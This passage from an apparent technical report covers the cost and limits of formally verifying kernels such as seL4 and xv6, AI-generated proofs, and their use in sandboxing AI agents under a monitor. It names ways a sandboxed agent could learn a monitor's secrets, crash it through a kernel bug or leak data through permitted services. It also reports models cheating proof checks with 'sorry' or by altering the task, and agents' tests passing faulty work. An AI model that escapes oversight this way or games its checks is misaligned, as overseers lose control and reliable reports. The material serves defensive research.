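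### Lines of code and lines of proof

A dash in this table means only that the table has no figure, not that nobody has published one.

| System | Code | Specification and proof | Labour | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, original proof | 8,700 lines of C | About 200,000 lines | About 20 person-years | Functional correctness on one core |
| seL4, all proofs in 2024 | About 10,000 lines of C, in many configurations | Over 1 million lines | Built over 15 years | Also integrity, confidentiality and correctness of the binary, in some configurations |
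| CertiKOS, multicore version | About 6,500 lines of C and assembly | — | Several person-years | Functional correctness |
| SeKVM | A core of a few thousand lines | — | — | Confidentiality and integrity of guests' data |
| VeriSMo | About 5,700 lines of Rust | About 10,800 lines, plus 5,400 for the machine model | — | Functional correctness, information flow, and confidentiality and integrity of the virtual machine |
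| Nitro Isolation Engine | — | About 260,000 lines in December 2025 and 330,000 by mid-2026 | — | Functional correctness, confidentiality and integrity for the verified operations |

Only two rows allow a fair ratio of proof to code. The original seL4 proof has about 23 lines for each line of C. VeriSMo has 1.9 lines of specification and proof for each line of Rust, or 2.8 if the machine model is included. Both VeriSMo figures leave out its macros and the libraries it uses. seL4's million lines of proof cover several processor types and several kinds of theorem, so dividing them by its 10,000 lines of C would give a misleading ratio of 100.

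Even the two fair ratios don't show that VeriSMo was twelve times easier to verify. VeriSMo's tool, Verus, passes most of the reasoning to the Z3 solver, so the developers write only the hints that Z3 needs. In Isabelle, people write out many more of the steps. Amazon Science also explains that much of the Nitro figure is specifications of the processor, the code and the security properties rather than proof.

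Sources disagree on the size of the original seL4 proof. Zhang and colleagues give 200,000 lines, Amazon Science gives about a quarter of a million, and *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives "over 100K". Wilson calls the Nitro proof "comparable in rigor" to seL4's, which the line counts can neither support nor refute.

The length of a proof can be a poor measure of the labour it took. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes the verification of xv6, a Unix-like teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly, in the Rocq proof assistant (formerly Coq). The part of the proof about the kernel itself has about 725,000 lines, or 109 for each line of code. That is nearly five times seL4's ratio, yet the proof took far less labour. An AI agent later translated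 the whole development into Lean, another proof assistant, and the translation was about half as long.

### A new scheduler for seL4

Mixed-criticality scheduling, a newer seL4 feature, shows why a modest change to a kernel can require a much larger change to its proof. The feature gives threads budgets of processor time, so it could help guarantee that a monitor gets its share while an agent is busy. *seL4 verification* (McInerney, 2024) reports that the feature added only about 15% more code. But it introduced two new kinds of kernel object and several system calls, lengthened many existing functions, and affected invariants the team had already proved.

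One loop was particularly awkward. The kernel divides a thread's budget into refills, which are amounts of time that become available at set moments. The next refill must be at least $2W$, where $W$ is the longest time that the kernel itself can take. If it is too small, the loop merges it with the refills that follow until the result is large enough.

Suppose $W$ is 10 microseconds and the refills are 5, 8, 4 and 10 microseconds. The first three add up to 17, which is less than 20, so the kernel adds the fourth and stops at 27. If the refills added up to only 15, the loop would never reach 20. To prove that the loop always ends, the verifiers need an invariant that holds for every active budget in the system,

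$$\sum_i r_i \ge 2W,$$

where $r_i$ is the size of refill $i$. They must then prove that every operation that can change a budget preserves it. They also have to show that adding the refills never overflows, and that the ring buffer in the C code always matches the simple list in the specification. By late 2024, the team had proved the invariants for the abstract specification and was still working on the refinement proofs.

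Other changes to seL4 have also required a lot of proof work. Von Tessin's 80-line fix to thread deletion needed 1,000 lines of proof for one invariant. When Sison's team added a record of memory addresses, proofs broke in hundreds of places.

### Concurrency, hardware and updates

Concurrency adds work because two pieces of code can each be correct alone and still fail together. In xv6, user programs and the kernel's error reporting write to the serial port through separate code paths. Each path checked that the port's buffer had space before writing a byte. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had proved each path correct, but the proof failed when they combined the two. If both paths checked when the buffer had room for only one more byte, both could write and overflow it. The fix was to make both paths use the same lock.

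Modeling the hardware also takes a lot of work. About 265,000 lines of the xv6 development describe the hardware rather than xv6 itself, including how RISC-V instructions execute, how page tables work and how devices behave. The next team to verify a RISC-V kernel could reuse much of this, just as Zhou and colleagues could reuse their machine model for another module on the same AMD hardware.

Each additional type of processor needs its own proofs. In 2024, McInerney counted 18 of seL4's 32 configurations as verified, so an operator has to check that a proof covers the exact processor and options in use.

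The verifiers must repair the proof after every change to the code. This is especially difficult for xv6 because its proof is about one compiled binary. Even a small edit moves functions to new addresses, and every proof that contains an old address must change. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the proof for 26 new versions of the kernel and could measure the work for 25 of them.

| Work to update the xv6 proof | Result |
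|---|---|
| Typical update | 35 minutes of an AI agent's time and 2 prompts from a person |
| Quickest update | 2 minutes |
| Slowest update, which changed a specification as well as addresses | 12.2 hours |
| Share of all the agents' time on the project | 1.8% |

Rechecking an intact proof is quick by comparison, taking about 81 minutes on a 24-core machine for xv6 and 6 minutes on a 32-core machine for VeriSMo.

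### From a verified kernel to a verified system

A verified kernel such as seL4 does not make the monitor running on it correct. Microkit, the framework for assembling seL4 systems, generates a complete system from a file in which an engineer lists the components, the memory they share and the channels between them. It supports only systems with a fixed set of components, so it could suit a server with one long-lived monitor but not a platform that continually creates sandboxes.

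Kocsis, Paturel and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying the seL4 Microkit*, used automatic solvers instead of hand-written proofs, so that engineers could change the code without having to redo the proofs themselves. Microkit's library has only about 300 lines of C, but it runs in user programs, which, unlike the single-core kernel, can be interrupted at any moment. Microkit limits this problem by running a component's event handlers one at a time, so nothing the handlers depend on can change unexpectedly except memory that the component deliberately shares.

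A proof about a complete system needs several links, and at the end of 2023 some were missing.

| What must be proved | State at the end of 2023 |
|---|---|
| The kernel's C code matches seL4's specification | Proved |
| seL4's specification matches the simpler version that the solvers use | Not proved |
| Microkit's library works correctly, given the simpler version | Proved automatically |
| The generated access rights match the engineer's file | Checked automatically for each system |
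| The start-up program sets up those access rights | Proved, but for a separate version of seL4 |
| Each component does its job, and together they satisfy the system's requirements | Long-term aim |

The code in the last row would probably take the most work to verify for an agent's sandbox. It includes the monitor, the network driver, the virtualiser between them and the code that reads the agent's messages. Together these are likely to be much longer than 300 lines. Each new monitor would also need its own specification, whereas anyone who uses the same kernel configuration can reuse the kernel proof.

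### Proofs written by AI

Finding proofs has traditionally taken most of the time in verification, and AI models have become much better at it since 2025. The evidence ranges from proofs of single functions to a proof of a whole kernel.

Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025) built *VeruSAGE-Bench* from 849 functions in eight Rust systems that people had already verified, including an operating system and a memory allocator. They removed the proofs but kept the code and its specifications. A model had to prove one function at a time, and Verus checked the proof. Many of the original proofs used lemmas, which are smaller statements that help to prove a larger one. In a harder version of the test, the team also removed the lemmas, so the model had to find its own.

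He and colleagues used a different method for seL4, training small models to suggest the next step of a proof, which Isabelle then tried. If Isabelle rejected a step, a program tried to repair it, for example by substituting a similar lemma. Other tools searched for counterexamples so that the system didn't waste time on false statements. When the search got stuck, an automatic prover tried to finish the proof. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to write a complete seL4 proof in one attempt, with an explanation of each step. *KVerus* (2026) presents a tool that finds the relevant definitions and lemmas in a large Rust project before a model writes the proof.

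| Work | Task | Model | Result | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 849 functions from verified Rust systems | Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% proved | Code, specifications and statements of lemmas |
| Yang and colleagues, harder version | 460 of those functions | Claude Opus 4.5 | 87% proved | Code and specifications |
| He and colleagues | seL4 theorems | Small trained models with Isabelle's tools | Up to 77.6% proved | Theorems and existing lemmas |
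| Zhang and colleagues | 660 important seL4 theorems | Trained model with 7 billion parameters | 51.67% proved | Theorems, definitions and existing lemmas |
| KVerus | Proofs in whole Rust projects | Language model with search tools | 51.0% proved | Code, specifications and review |
| Kaashoek and Zeldovich | The whole xv6 kernel | Claude Code | Complete proof in 102 days | Main design and 6,058 prompts |

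The percentages show rapid progress. An earlier attempt on the benchmark that He and colleagues used proved fewer than 10% of the theorems in its test set. But we can't rank the methods by these percentages, because the theorems differ in difficulty.

The high scores are unlikely to come from memorised proofs. One of the eight Rust systems was still private when Yang and colleagues began their tests, and Opus 4.5 proved 93% of its functions. Language models also completed 33 proofs that human experts had left unfinished in an operating-system project. Opus 4.5 was weak at breaking up hard problems. On the most difficult project, it proved only 41% of the functions without human lemmas, at an average cost of $96 each, compared with about $14 for an ordinary task.

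He and colleagues also estimate that their tool reduced experts' proof-writing effort by 71.1% on average. If writing proofs had taken all of seL4's original 20 person-years, the tool would have cut that to about 6. The real saving would be smaller, because the seL4 team also had to write specifications and work out the invariants.

The xv6 project is a test case for that larger job. The agents wrote the proofs and many intermediate specifications, while Kaashoek and Zeldovich chose the overall method and designed the main abstractions. They typed about 59 prompts a day. Half were 13 words or fewer, often just an instruction to finish a particular proof. In the longer ones, they mostly told an agent which abstraction to use or rejected one it had proposed. The Claude subscriptions cost under $3,000, not counting the rented computers or the researchers' time.

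If both researchers worked on it every day, the project took little more than half a person-year, compared with 20 for seL4. Some of the difference is because the xv6 team could build on Iris and many earlier verification projects that did not exist when the seL4 work began. Kaashoek and Zeldovich are also experts, and nobody has yet shown that an ordinary engineering team could do the same.

The result is also incomplete for a sandbox. It includes a theorem that an untrusted program in xv6's own sandbox can't corrupt the kernel or change any files except those already open to it. It doesn't establish noninterference, so an agent might still learn a monitor's secrets, and it doesn't guarantee that a program will keep making progress.

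### Why nobody has to trust the AI

No one needs to read a proof written by an AI model, even if it is a million lines long, because the small core of the proof assistant checks every step and rejects any invented lemma or invalid inference. It doesn't matter whether the proof came from an expert, a model or a random search.

Readers still have to check exactly what the theorem states and assumes. The xv6 theorem about commands typed at the console depends on about 4,600 lines of definitions written by the team, plus a 21,000-line model of RISC-V processors. That is a lot to read, but much less than the 1.27 million lines the agents wrote.

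A model can also cheat in ways a careless check would miss. Isabelle's "sorry" command accepts a statement without proof, so Zhang and colleagues rejected any answer that used it. Yang and colleagues ran a separate program to stop models from altering the task. For xv6, Rocq listed every axiom the final theorem relied on.

Tools based on solvers offer less protection, because a bug in a large solver such as Z3 could let a false proof through. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents running mainly on Claude Opus 5.5 built verified programs that check solvers' answers. The agents' own tests repeatedly passed on faulty work. One checker passed verification although the code that printed its answer could print the wrong verdict. Independent review and tests that used other methods caught such errors. An agent itself noticed and reported one faulty check, which compared no files because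 the file names were wrong.

### Specifications still need people

A proof checker can't verify that a specification describes what people want. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) gives an example from security software that AI agents wrote and verified. An agent swapped two fields in the calculation of encryption keys for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. The code still satisfied every proof obligation because the specification did not rule out the swapped order. Only a test against OpenSSH, the usual implementation, exposed the mistake. The two programs completed their opening exchange, but the first encrypted message failed.

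SSH has a published standard to compare with. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes verifying cryptography with the help of AI agents, starting from such standards. But no standard specifies what an agent may learn about its monitor, or which of the agent's requests a filter should refuse. The operator has to decide both, and an AI model that writes the specification may only describe what the code already does, as Moon and Varshney found.

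Assumptions about hardware also need checking. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 tests on their hardware model and on three reference systems, and found 35 differences. For example, their first disk model carried out requests in the order they arrived, but the emulator QEMU sometimes reordered them. The driver's original proof was valid only for disks that never reorder requests, so the researchers had to correct the model and then repair the proof.

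### Is full proof worth the cost?

Methods that take less work than proof can find many of the same bugs. Engineers can test the code with large numbers of random inputs, or use a bounded checker, which examines every possibility up to some limit, such as ten repetitions of a loop. Mulligan reports that AWS uses both methods on the Nitro Isolation Engine, including Kani, a bounded checker for Rust. An operator can also reduce the amount of trusted code without proving anything about it.

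Bounded checking can miss bugs that appear only after many operations, such as one in xv6. Files can have several names, called links, and the kernel counts them. Creating enough links to one file made the count overflow and become negative, and deleting a link could then crash the kernel. In a sandbox, an agent could use such a bug to stop the monitor. A check of every sequence of up to 100 operations would miss it. One test starting from the largest possible count could find it in seconds, but somebody has to think of that test, whereas the researchers could not complete the proof until they had dealt with the overflow.

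Proof also found a problem that years of testing on the usual system could not have revealed. RISC-V processors can update certain page-table markers automatically, but only if the kernel turns this feature on. xv6 didn't, so it would have failed on a processor that followed the specification. It worked in testing because its developers used only QEMU, which turns the feature on by default.

Reducing the trusted code is usually worth doing first, since it makes both testing and proof easier. But small programs can have serious flaws too. Zhou and colleagues found one in VeriSMo that AMD's own security module shared:

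1. The guest asks the module to share one of its pages with the hypervisor.
2. A malicious hypervisor replaces the memory behind that page with memory that holds the module's secret key.
3. The guest asks for the page to become private again.
4. The module approves the request and gives the guest access to the key.

The fix was to erase the page before returning it to the guest. Rust's compiler could not have caught this mistake, because every memory access was valid under the language's rules. AMD corrected its module after the team reported the flaw in 2023, but early versions of a successor that reused AMD's code still had it.

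The best argument against a full proof is that it may address the wrong risk. Twenty person-years spent verifying a kernel won't stop an agent from sending secrets through a service the operator has permitted. A company with a handful of agents would probably do better to spend the money on a stricter policy and better tests of the monitor. A proof makes more sense for a cloud provider, which can spread the cost over many thousands of servers. Few operators need to pay for a kernel proof themselves, because they can use seL4 or rent a server with the Nitro engine.

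AI-written proofs strengthen the case for verification most where the code changes often. When people repaired proofs by hand, a team might have put off a useful feature because the repair would take months. If an agent can make most repairs in half an hour, as was the case for xv6, developers can release the corrected proof with the new code. Until developers release the corrected proof, an operator who installs an urgent security update may be running a kernel that the published proof no longer covers.
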